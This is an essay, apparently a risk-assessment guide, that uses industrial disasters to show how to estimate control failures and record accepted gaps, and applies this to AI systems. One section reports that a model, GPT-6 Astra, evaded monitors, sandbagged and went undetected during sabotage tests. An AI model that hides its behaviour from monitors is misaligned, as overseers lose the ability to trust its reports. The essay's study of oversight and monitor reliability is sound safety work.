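| Gap | No engineer reads the commands an agent runs while working |
| Accepted by | The head of platform security, with the written agreement of the team responsible for customer data |
| Estimate | Two damaging commands a year, from one in the past six months; the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 11 a year |
| Until | 31 March, when the isolated environment should be ready; if nobody renews the acceptance, the agents lose access |
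| Reopens if | Another damaging command occurs, the agent's model changes, or the agent gains access to another system |

The agents should lose their access by default after the expiry date of 31 March. Otherwise, the company could forget about the gap without consequence. The head of platform security has a decision to defend, so it also helps if somebody else checks the reopening conditions.

The estimate is only useful if the organisation has already decided how much risk it will tolerate. Ziosi and colleagues give examples of such limits from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

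AI developers mostly use thresholds for what a model can do, which show that a model could be dangerous but not how much harm is likely once the controls are in place. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires a safety margin, to allow for tests that underestimate a model's abilities, improvements after the tests, and users who get round the controls. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often leave this margin out.

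### Fukushima Daiichi and the estimate of 2008

Nearly three years before the 2011 wave struck, TEPCO had an estimate close to its height. The table combines figures from the interim report and the Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011).

| Height | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 3.1 m | Design tsunami in the original permits, from a wave recorded at a nearby port in 1960 |
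| 4 m | Original base of the seawater pumps |
| 5.7 m, later 6.1 m | TEPCO's revised maximum, using the engineers' method of 2002 |
| Over 9 m | TEPCO's 2008 estimate from a model of a tsunami in the year 869 |
| 10 m | Base of the reactor and turbine buildings |
| Over 15 m | TEPCO's 2008 estimate from a government assessment of earthquake risk |
| Over 15 m | The tsunami of 11 March 2011 |

(NAIIC's diagram of the plant gives a flood level of 14 metres, still well above the base of the buildings.)

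TEPCO set both 2008 estimates aside. It considered the higher one hypothetical, because its analysts had taken a model of an earthquake about 200 kilometres to the north and moved it to the Fukushima coast. TEPCO calls this a "trial calculation". The model behind the lower estimate, 9 metres, was not yet final.

These objections had some merit. The seismologists interviewed for the Investigation Committee's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* had generally not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake in the area, and had disagreed about whether a smaller one could cause a large tsunami off Fukushima. Some researchers now think the 2011 disaster combined two types of tsunami that nobody had expected to occur together, so the 15-metre estimate may have been nearly right partly by luck.

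But there was much less doubt about what the wave would do than about the wave itself. According to NAIIC, TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. They could have bought some protection while the seismologists were still arguing. The Investigation Committee found that the site lacked the batteries, power-supply vehicles and cables it needed for such an emergency. These would surely have cost far less than a new sea wall.

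TEPCO also estimated the chance of a tsunami above the design height at around 1 in 10,000 a year and concluded that the risk was not high. Under the UK standard quoted earlier, a risk of death becomes unacceptable at about that level. The comparison is rough because a wave slightly above the design height might kill nobody, but the Investigation Committee thought a wave far above it would very probably lead to a severe accident.

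The figure also depended on a disputed model. Suppose there was one chance in four that the model was wrong and that the true rate was 1 in 1,000 a year. The overall probability would then be

(0.75 × 0.0001) + (0.25 × 0.001) = 0.000325

or more than three times TEPCO's figure. About three quarters of that comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. An acceptance that records only the model's output leaves out most of the risk.

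NAIIC accused TEPCO of using probability inconsistently. The company cited a low probability as grounds for doing nothing, but also argued that probabilistic methods were too uncertain to justify countermeasures. If the methods were that uncertain, a low estimate couldn't justify going without defences either.

Nobody had accepted the risk in a way that an outsider could examine. NAIIC found that the regulator knew about the delays, gave no specific instructions and kept no records of its evaluations of the tsunami defences. TEPCO was supposed to finish checking the plant against a new earthquake guideline by June 2009, but decided by itself to postpone this to January 2016. NAIIC blamed collusion between the company, the regulators and the government. The government's Investigation Committee was milder. Its *Wrap-up and Recommendations* attributes the scale of the accident to a combination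 of failings in prevention, preparation and response.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The gap at Fukushima was only theoretical until 2011, but engineers on the US space shuttle could inspect their control for damage after almost every flight. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers did not intend the gas to damage the rings. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded an O-ring, and they found more damage on later flights. On 28 January 1986 a joint on Challenger's right booster leaked, and all seven people on board died.

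The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers, which reported in 1986, traced how NASA and the company that made the boosters came to accept the damage. In 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, and the next year it waived its own requirement for one. In 1985, after gas had eroded a backup ring, the manager of the booster project imposed a constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. The senior managers who approved Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. NASA therefore had a condition for reopening the question, but the manager who had to apply it could also waive it.

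The estimates were also weak. On one flight the gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, and some officials called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. The erosion showed that something was wrong with the design, and its depth on one flight was little help in predicting its depth on the next.

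The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That record is compatible (at 95 per cent confidence) with a chance of disaster as high as 12 per cent per flight, even if conditions were similar on every flight. But at Challenger's last launch the air temperature was 36°F (2°C), 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than at any earlier launch.

The evening before, managers had looked for a link between temperature and damage by comparing only the flights with damage, and had found no clear pattern. The commission included the undamaged flights as well, and found that damage had occurred on four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above and on every colder launch. An assessor who studies only the occasions when a control performed poorly can easily make the same mistake as the managers.

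In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. People grow so used to a departure from how the design was meant to perform that they stop seeing it as one. She argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules, and that each decision to accept the departure seemed reasonable given the one before. If she is right, stricter obedience to the rules would not have saved Challenger. NASA might have prevented the accident by setting, before the first flight, a limit that the booster project could not waive alone.

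Similarly, Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers increasingly judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the difference from a baseline such as their own previous model or a competitor's, and warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each new model is allowed 10 per cent more risk than the last, the risk more than doubles after eight releases. A decision to accept a risk should therefore state the total risk as well as the increase.

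### How much is known about AI controls

An assessor of an AI system will usually have less evidence than TEPCO or NASA had. Standards require organisations to consider how well their controls work in operation, including how they might fail. In older industries, practitioners have learned the limits of common controls through long use. Ziosi and colleagues find that the equivalent evidence for the most advanced AI is "severely limited", because many of the controls are new and some have no sustained record in real conditions.

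The reviewed evidence on AI controls is also uneven. Removing dangerous material from a model's training data may lastingly keep knowledge of a complex scientific subject out of the model, but seems to work less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A single coverage figure for "data filtering" would hide this difference. *Red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, depends heavily on the testers' skill and regularly misses failures that appear after release, so the list of known gaps it produces is a minimum. This is a good reason to accept gaps in AI controls only for short periods and to record a wide range for the estimate.

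### Restricting use: GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI faced a gap of this kind and chose to restrict use. On 1 September it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

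OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. In the company's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent matters because attackers can try again. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one getting past the refusals would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent. This helps explain why OpenAI might not want to rely on refusals alone, but it is not an estimate of successful attacks, because real attempts are not independent and the company also uses automated filters and takes action against abusive accounts.

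OpenAI therefore limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it later to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Two days later it launched the model more widely but kept the restriction on advanced cyber work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get the model first, followed by paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "in the coming days". Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the released version would do defensive tasks such as secure code review, but that OpenAI was blocking it from creating exploits for the time being.

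Restricting customers does little about harmful actions that the model takes on its own, which can also happen inside OpenAI. To control those actions, OpenAI relies on training and on monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions. *Safety overview* (2026), which OpenAI published at launch, discloses that these monitors can fail. When testers told Astra to evade them, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes escaped notice while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because testers had instructed it to evade monitoring, and partly because it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in other tests. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests, and such evidence is harder to trust when the model can hide its behaviour.

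The two announcements are incomplete as acceptance records. OpenAI disclosed the gaps and gave some of its estimates, but it did not name anyone who had accepted the remaining risk. It promised to keep investigating the monitors without saying what result would make it withdraw the model. It also gave no date for extending the advanced cyber features and no test that the safeguards must pass first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it will have a commercial reason to widen access. If it published a passing threshold beforehand, such as the largest share of new attacks that may get through, outsiders could check whether it had lifted the restriction because the risk had fallen.

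## Finding unexpected technical, organisational and human failures

An acceptance record can only cover known gaps. Controls also fail on occurrences they were designed to handle, and the people relying on them often find out during the emergency. An assessor can't list these failures in advance, but can look for the conditions that produce them and estimate *q*, how often the control fails on demand.

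### The overfilled tank at Buncefield

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank could hold 6 million litres and had two controls against overfilling. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and set off alarms at three heights. An independent switch, set higher, was meant to sound a final alarm and close the pipeline valves automatically.

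At 03:05 the gauge stuck. Its reading stayed flat while the tank kept filling, so none of its alarms sounded. The switch didn't work either. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and about 24 minutes later the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, but the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet because it was early on a Sunday.

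Two regulators, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the Environment Agency, investigated jointly as the "Competent Authority" for major hazards. According to their report, *Buncefield*, the switch had a test lever. Raising the lever set off the alarm without petrol reaching the switch. The tester was then supposed to return the lever to horizontal and padlock it. The lever could also go down, because some customers used the same switch to detect low levels, but on Tank 912 the lower position disabled the switch. The manufacturer hadn't explained this to the maintenance contractor, whose staff seem to have thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering. They installed the switch without one, so after a test the lever could stay down or drop by itself.

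The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor. Nobody identified the cause. The faults didn't go into the electronic defect log, so the operations manager didn't know how often they happened.

### Technical failures and the limits of testing

Some technical faults are random, such as a component wearing out at an unpredictable time. Others are design errors, present in every copy of the control from the first day, so replacing one unit with an identical one doesn't fix them. The Buncefield lever had a design error. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin to stop the lever from going below the horizontal.

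Either sort of fault can stay hidden in a control that is normally idle. A family notices a broken boiler within hours because the house gets cold, but may live with a broken smoke alarm for years. The usual remedy is to test the control regularly, and simple arithmetic shows how much protection this gives.

Suppose hidden faults arise at random at a rate of λ a year, and somebody tests the control every *T* years and repairs any fault at once. The chance of a fault in one interval is about λ*T*. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts for half the interval, *T*/2, before the test finds it. The share of time for which the control is out of action is therefore about

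λ*T* × (*T*/2) ÷ *T* = λ*T*/2

With one fault every ten years on average (λ = 0.1) and a yearly test, the control is unavailable 5 per cent of the time. Quarterly testing reduces this to 1.25 per cent. The formula is a good approximation when λ*T* is small (the exact figure for yearly testing is 4.8 per cent). If the dangerous events come at random times, this unavailability is also the hidden faults' contribution to *q*.

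The formula assumes the test finds every fault, but the landlord's test button can't reveal a blocked sensor. Suppose the button reveals 80 per cent of faults, and the others remain until the landlord replaces the alarm after ten years. With λ = 0.1 and quarterly tests, the faults the button reveals make the alarm unavailable 1 per cent of the time, and the others add about 9.4 per cent. Pressing the button monthly would lower the total only from 10.4 to 9.7 per cent. Blowing test smoke into the alarm once a year would lower it to about 2 per cent, because this checks whether the alarm detects smoke.

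The formula also assumes that the test does no damage. At Buncefield, a switch with its lever hanging down could pass the test because the tester began by raising the lever, which could drop again once released. More frequent tests wouldn't have revealed the problem, and each pass would have made people more confident in a switch that might not work. A tester can guard against this by checking the control's state after the test as well as its response during it.

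Faults can also go unnoticed in controls that are in constant use. The Buncefield gauge was on screen all night, but a flat reading is normal for a tank that isn't filling. Later versions of the gauging system could compare the reading with data on whether the tank was being filled and raise an alarm if the two disagreed. Similarly, if a monitor on an AI system reports no alerts, it may have found nothing wrong or it may have stopped receiving data. Sending it a known bad example every day would distinguish the two.

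If a control is easy to test repeatedly, as a software filter is, the assessor can estimate *q* by running many trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *q* is about 1 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, 300 trials without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100. In general, *n* trials without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

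The trials must also resemble real occurrences. A tester who sends a filter 300 rewordings of one harmful request learns a lot about that request, but perhaps not much more about the filter than from a single trial.

### Organisational failures and gradual decline

A control can weaken over years without anybody deciding to weaken it. The amount of fuel passing through the Buncefield site had increased fourfold since the late 1960s, and much of the increase came when a neighbouring terminal closed in 2002. There was less spare room in the tanks and there were more tanker drivers to deal with. The supervisors worked five 12-hour shifts in a row, and with overtime sometimes reached 84 hours in seven days. They couldn't see the flow rates in two of the three pipelines. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one of those two rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told them.

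*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), written at the University of York, concludes that established safety controls are effective where organisations use them, but that systems are growing more complex faster than the methods for managing them are improving. An assessor should therefore compare the present workload and surroundings with those the control was designed for. This matters even when nothing has broken. For example, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes "passive" loss of control, in which people stop meaningfully overseeing an AI system.

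Regular test results can show such a decline, but only if somebody looks at the trend. Suppose the engineers who review the AI agent's code block 49, 48, 47 and then 46 of 50 planted weaknesses in successive quarters. They pass every time, because the pass mark is 45. With only 50 cases, the fall could be chance, so the assessor should compare it with how many reviews each engineer does and how long they spend on each review.

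Unclear ownership also weakens controls. The company legally responsible for the Buncefield tank was a joint venture with a board but no employees. One of its parent companies, Total, ran the site, and an outside contractor looked after the switch and the gauge. Another contractor wrote the safety report, which the board, meeting twice a year, never scrutinised. Everyone could assume that somebody else understood the switch. As well as checking that a control record names an owner, the assessor should therefore ask that owner to explain how the control works, when somebody last tested it and what would make it unsafe to rely on.

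Maintenance had lapsed before. In early April 2004 people at the site knew that the previous switch on Tank 912 wasn't working, but they kept using the tank and didn't fit a new switch until 1 July. Another busy petrol tank had gone at least nine months without a working switch.

Audits are supposed to find such problems, and independent auditors had visited Buncefield. The Competent Authority found that they had checked whether a safety system was in place but not whether anyone used it or it worked. Total's head office had issued a manual that might well have prevented the explosion if the site had followed it. Auditors can avoid this mistake by choosing one safety-critical part from the documents and asking to see it at the plant, along with its last test and the repair that followed. An audit is still a sample taken on a particular day, often with advance notice, so it can miss what staff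 do differently on a busy night.

Near-miss reports cover the rest of the year, but they depend on somebody recognising a near miss and writing it down. The stuck gauge didn't seem worth reporting because a supervisor could free it quickly. Staff also saw leaks in the concrete walls meant to contain spilled fuel, but managers never treated these as near misses, and the walls leaked badly during the fire. A low number of reports may therefore mean that little goes wrong or that few people report it. The assessor can compare the reports with a record kept for another purpose. At Buncefield, the contractor's call-outs would probably have revealed an unreliable gauge even though the defect log didn't.

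Talking to staff would also have helped. One supervisor, who no longer trusted the gauge, had asked for a backup switch. Supervisors had brought a small alarm clock into the control room, partly to remind them when tanks were nearly full. The operations manager had offered to resign because of the pressure. At the criminal trial, the judge blamed "slackness, inefficiency and a more-or-less complacent approach" to safety more than cost-cutting. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

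### Human failures

People fail in several ways that need different remedies. A slip happens when someone intends the right action but does another. For example, a code reviewer might mean to reject a change but click "approve", and a confirmation step may help. If someone correctly carries out a plan that is wrong, they have made a mistake. The contractor's staff who left off the padlock made a mistake because they lacked a piece of information, so telling them to be more careful would not have helped.

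In other cases people knowingly break a rule, often because it conflicts with getting the work done. Buncefield supervisors occasionally let the petrol rise past the gauge's highest alarm when storage was short. It isn't clear that this broke a rule, since the written procedures didn't say when it was acceptable. If many people break the same rule, the assessor should probably examine the rule and the workload before blaming the people.

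A drill shows whether people can carry out a response in the time available, and it can also expose technical faults. The control-room screen at Buncefield had a red button that was supposed to close all the valves at the tanks in an emergency. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know this. A single drill that required someone to press it would have revealed the problem. But staff in a drill are usually alert and expecting trouble, so a successful drill on a weekday morning is weak evidence of how a supervisor would perform at the end of a fifth 12-hour night shift. Drills also miss slips in routine work, but a company can look for these by planting errors among ordinary tasks.

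### Too much trust in a machine

The Buncefield supervisors relied on alarms to know when to act, so a silent alarm seemed to mean that the tank was safe. People who work with AI can make a similar error by trusting advice because it sounds confident. This matters for risk controls because many developers rely on a person to catch the AI's mistakes.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were given six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without access to the AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent.

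Another experiment also measured confidence. People with access to the AI were right 10 per cent of the time and rated their confidence at about 76 out of 100, while people without it were right 28 per cent of the time and rated theirs at about 30. When participants could win or lose 10 cents on each answer, they asked for advice slightly less often, but those with access to the AI were still right only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those without it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. With no money at stake, people who saw it declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent for people who didn't see it.

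These figures can't be used to estimate *q* for a professional reviewer, because the subject was film trivia, the stakes were tiny, and the researchers had picked questions to make the AI fail. But the loss of "I don't know" is worrying, because an unsure reviewer should pass the case to somebody else, and the experiments suggest that a ready answer makes people much less likely to notice that they are unsure.

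*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that whether people learn to distrust an unreliable AI assistant depends on feedback. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The assistant always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate assistant 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without feedback, they followed the accurate assistant no more often than the inaccurate one (38 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent).

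Most reviewers don't get this feedback. An engineer who approves a harmful change may hear about it only months later, or never. The quarterly test with planted weaknesses could provide some of this feedback if the security team showed each engineer which weaknesses they had missed. The experiments suggest that this would help, although five conversations are a short time to form a habit.

Giving reviewers more information may not help them catch an AI's errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. They overrode 44 per cent of its wrong advice with the plainest display and 35 per cent with the richest. The richer display also led them to accept more of the correct advice, 77 per cent instead of 68, so it made them more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. They would have got more answers right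 by always following the AI, but a safety reviewer's job is to catch the AI's errors, and the richer display was worse for that.

### Foreseeable classes of failure

Nobody at Buncefield seems to have foreseen that a missing padlock would disable the switch, but they could have foreseen that a test might leave a safety device disabled. The Competent Authority said the investigation had produced no new lessons about preventing major accidents. Investigators of the 1998 gas explosion at Longford in Australia had already described three problems that were also present at Buncefield: poor communication at shift handovers, a lack of engineering expertise on site, and failure to assess changes to equipment.

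An assessor can therefore ask about classes of failure without imagining each instance. Even someone who has never heard of the padlock can usefully ask what could leave a control switched off after a test, who would notice if it stopped working, and what has changed since it was last tested.

A failure from a foreseeable class still counts as an unexpected failure, not a known inability. The designers meant the switch to handle an overfull tank, so that case was within its coverage. The assessor can foresee that the switch will fail on some fraction of such demands, and this fraction belongs in *q* even when nobody can say which fault will cause the failure.

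### Controls that fail together

A second control should catch what the first one misses. If two controls each fail 1 time in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Suppose instead that a tenth of each control's failures come from a cause they share. The shared cause makes both fail with probability 0.001, and the remaining failures coincide by chance with probability 0.009². Together this gives

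0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081

or about 1 in 925, nearly eleven times as often as the independent figure. Adding a third control with the same shared cause would only improve this to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared portion, so that a twentieth of the failures have a common cause, would improve it to about 1 in 1,700 with no extra control.

The gauge and the switch at Buncefield had different faults, and on a diagram they would have counted as two independent layers. But the same contractor maintained the gauge and had installed the switch, and the same overworked managers were responsible for both. Having two devices also made it easier to tolerate faults in either one. The Competent Authority noted that the unreliable gauge increased the site's dependence on the switch, while the disabled switch increased its dependence on the gauge, and managers never looked at the two together. An assessor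 can look for a common cause by comparing the "depends on" and "owner" fields of the two control records. Entries that appear in both, such as a contractor, a power supply or a software update, are the first things to investigate.

### When one AI model guards another

Developers sometimes use one AI model to check another's output. If the checker is a copy of the model it checks, both have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. A question that misleads the model into giving a wrong answer may also mislead the checker into approving it.

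Asking the same model again is a poor way to check its answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) asked AI models to judge answers to questions about medical images. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjusting for some models accepting more answers overall. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small language models for rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly.

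A guard of this kind can still be worth having. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons a model may catch errors it made earlier. It can focus on one claim instead of a whole task, look up a source, repeat a calculation or follow a checklist people have written from past failures. All of these give the guard something the first model didn't have or didn't use. These reasons don't apply if the guard sees the same material and answers the same question.

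Using a different model helps, but often less than people expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. The errors of more accurate models agreed more often.

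Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models as judges, which had to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies and were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong with probability *q* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong with probability

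*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

If two judges were each wrong 8 per cent of the time (*q* = 0.08) and their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.64 per cent of the time. If their errors were correlated at *ρ* = 0.56, both would be wrong 4.8 per cent of the time, more than seven times as often. Hossain and colleagues measured a ratio of 7.7.

They also convert the correlation *ρ* among *n* judges into an effective number of independent judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). The table uses this formula to compare their results with those for the small models and those of *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), in which three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions. One of them, GPT-4o, is now old.

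| Models | Task | Error correlation | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 answers from one small model | Rough estimates | 0.91 | 1.1 | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* |
| 30 answers, each from a different small model | Rough estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 | *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* |
| 3 models from different companies | Forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |
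| 3 leading models from different companies | Judging responses | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 10 judges built from 5 small models | Judging responses | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |

The tasks differ, so the rows don't form a ranking. The effective number also doesn't measure the judges' accuracy. The ten judges in the last row were the most independent, but they averaged only 63 per cent accuracy on a shared set of 400 pairs.

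Studies disagree about whether choosing a guard from another company or model family reduces shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed in their errors somewhat more than models from different companies, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 within families of image-reading models and 0.53 between them. But Hossain and colleagues found leading models from different companies about as correlated as models from the same company. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another family shared no fewer errors with the main judge. A difference in company or model family is therefore only weak evidence that a guard's errors will be independent of the main model's.

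A weaker model's errors may be more independent of a leading model's. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. But small models miss more, and a majority vote of six leading judges and five small ones was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared errors from ordinary text. They had 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how many patterns each pair of models had in common. On ten separate sets of questions, even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would produce, but this excess was about half as large as for the most similar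 pairs. The measure could help a developer draw up a shortlist of guards, though the researchers haven't yet tested whether guards chosen this way catch more errors.

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 8 per cent), whereas a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. Mistakes in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, so the true figure could be lower. But if every available model fails on some inputs, adding more of them won't protect against those failures.

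An assessor should directly measure how often two controls fail together. Suppose a company's model and its guard each miss 1 harmful request in 100, and the company claims that both miss the same request only 1 time in 10,000. If the assessor tested 300 harmful requests and found no joint failures, the joint rate could still be near 1 per cent, a hundred times the claimed figure. Confirming the claim this way would take about 30,000 requests. An easier test is to collect 100 harmful requests that have already got past the model and send them to the guard. If the two fail independently, the guard should miss about one of them. If it misses 11, the joint rate is about 1 in 900, and the company should look for what the model and the guard have in common.

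## Finding the new risks that a control creates

Even a control that works exactly as intended can cause harm. These harms make up *g* in the formula for yearly harm, and ordinary tests of the control rarely reveal them.

A control can be hazardous in itself, weaken another control, or use up people's attention with false alarms. It can also encourage people to take more risk, move the risk elsewhere, or hide the warning signs that assessors relied on. One accident may involve several of these mechanisms.

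### The cockpit door on Germanwings flight 9525

After terrorists hijacked four airliners on 11 September 2001, aviation authorities required reinforced cockpit doors. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the French air accident investigators, explains how the door worked on a Germanwings Airbus A320. A crew member in the cabin could ask to enter by typing a code on a keypad. If the pilots didn't respond, an emergency code would open the door after 15 seconds. But anyone in the cockpit could override both codes with a "lock" switch, which disabled the keypad for five minutes. They could press the switch again at any time. Without the override, a hijacker could have got in by forcing a flight attendant to reveal the emergency code.

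On 24 March 2015 the captain left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. Half a minute later the co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He didn't respond to the door buzzer, four calls on the interphone or violent blows on the door. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes after the descent began, killing all 150 people on board. Investigators found no technical fault that could have contributed to the crash.

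The door's designers and regulators had considered several side effects and adjusted the rules to account for unconscious pilots, sudden loss of cabin pressure and rescue after a crash. But according to the BEA, they had "not fully considered" a threat from inside the cockpit, although pilots had deliberately crashed airliners before 2001. A more recent warning came sixteen months before the Germanwings crash, when a captain flying for a Mozambican airline locked his co-pilot out and crashed the aircraft in Namibia, killing 33 people.

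Flight 9525 might have crashed even with an unlocked door. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, the captain got back into the cockpit and tried to pull the aircraft out of a dive, but the relief co-pilot kept pushing the nose down, and 217 people died. So *g* should include only the share of such crashes that a returning pilot would have prevented. On flight 9525, about six and a half minutes passed between the first buzz at the door and the impact, so with an unlocked door the captain would have had some chance of preventing the crash.

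### Controls that are hazardous in themselves

Some controls work by introducing something powerful, such as a drug, a machine or privileged software. Its unwanted effects can harm the people or equipment that the control is meant to protect.

IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009) gives the example of clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that reduced suicides and helped patients whom other drugs had failed. But in 1975 doctors in Finland reported that 16 of 2,260 patients had suffered a dangerous loss of white blood cells, and that eight of the 16 had died. The manufacturer withdrew the drug, then reintroduced it after new trials, and many countries made regular blood tests compulsory. The tests could detect the loss of white blood cells before it killed anyone, so patients could still benefit from the drug. IRGC treats monitoring for side effects as part of the duty to anticipate them, and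 also recommends preparing a contingency plan.

Security software can harm computers in a similar way. CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early enough to catch malicious software that loads before ordinary programs. An error in code running in the kernel can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how such an error crashed computers on 19 July 2024.

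The company regularly sent out small configuration updates so that Falcon could recognise new kinds of attack. One type of update, introduced that February, had 21 fields to compare with data from the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed, because the test cases and the first few updates had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never needed the missing value. The July update was the first to put a specific condition in that field. When Falcon tried to read the 21st value, it went past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike used a program to check updates before release, but this program was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

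The update disabled more than 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes machines that kept restarting and crashing. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports that airlines, banks and healthcare services were among those affected. An airline's computers and a hospital's would normally have had little reason to fail on the same morning, but installing the same product gave them a common cause of failure.

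CrowdStrike now releases these updates in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. If it had first sent the July update to 1 per cent of the machines that crashed, and had stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But a staged release also makes the remaining machines wait for protection against a new attack. An assessor would want to know how long each stage lasts and how quickly attacks usually spread.

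### Controls that weaken other controls

A new control may take staff, money, space or access that an older one needs. The older control then works less well, even though it still appears in the plans. Airlines carry two pilots partly so that one can take over from the other. On flight 9525, the locked cockpit door defeated that control by keeping the captain out after he stepped outside.

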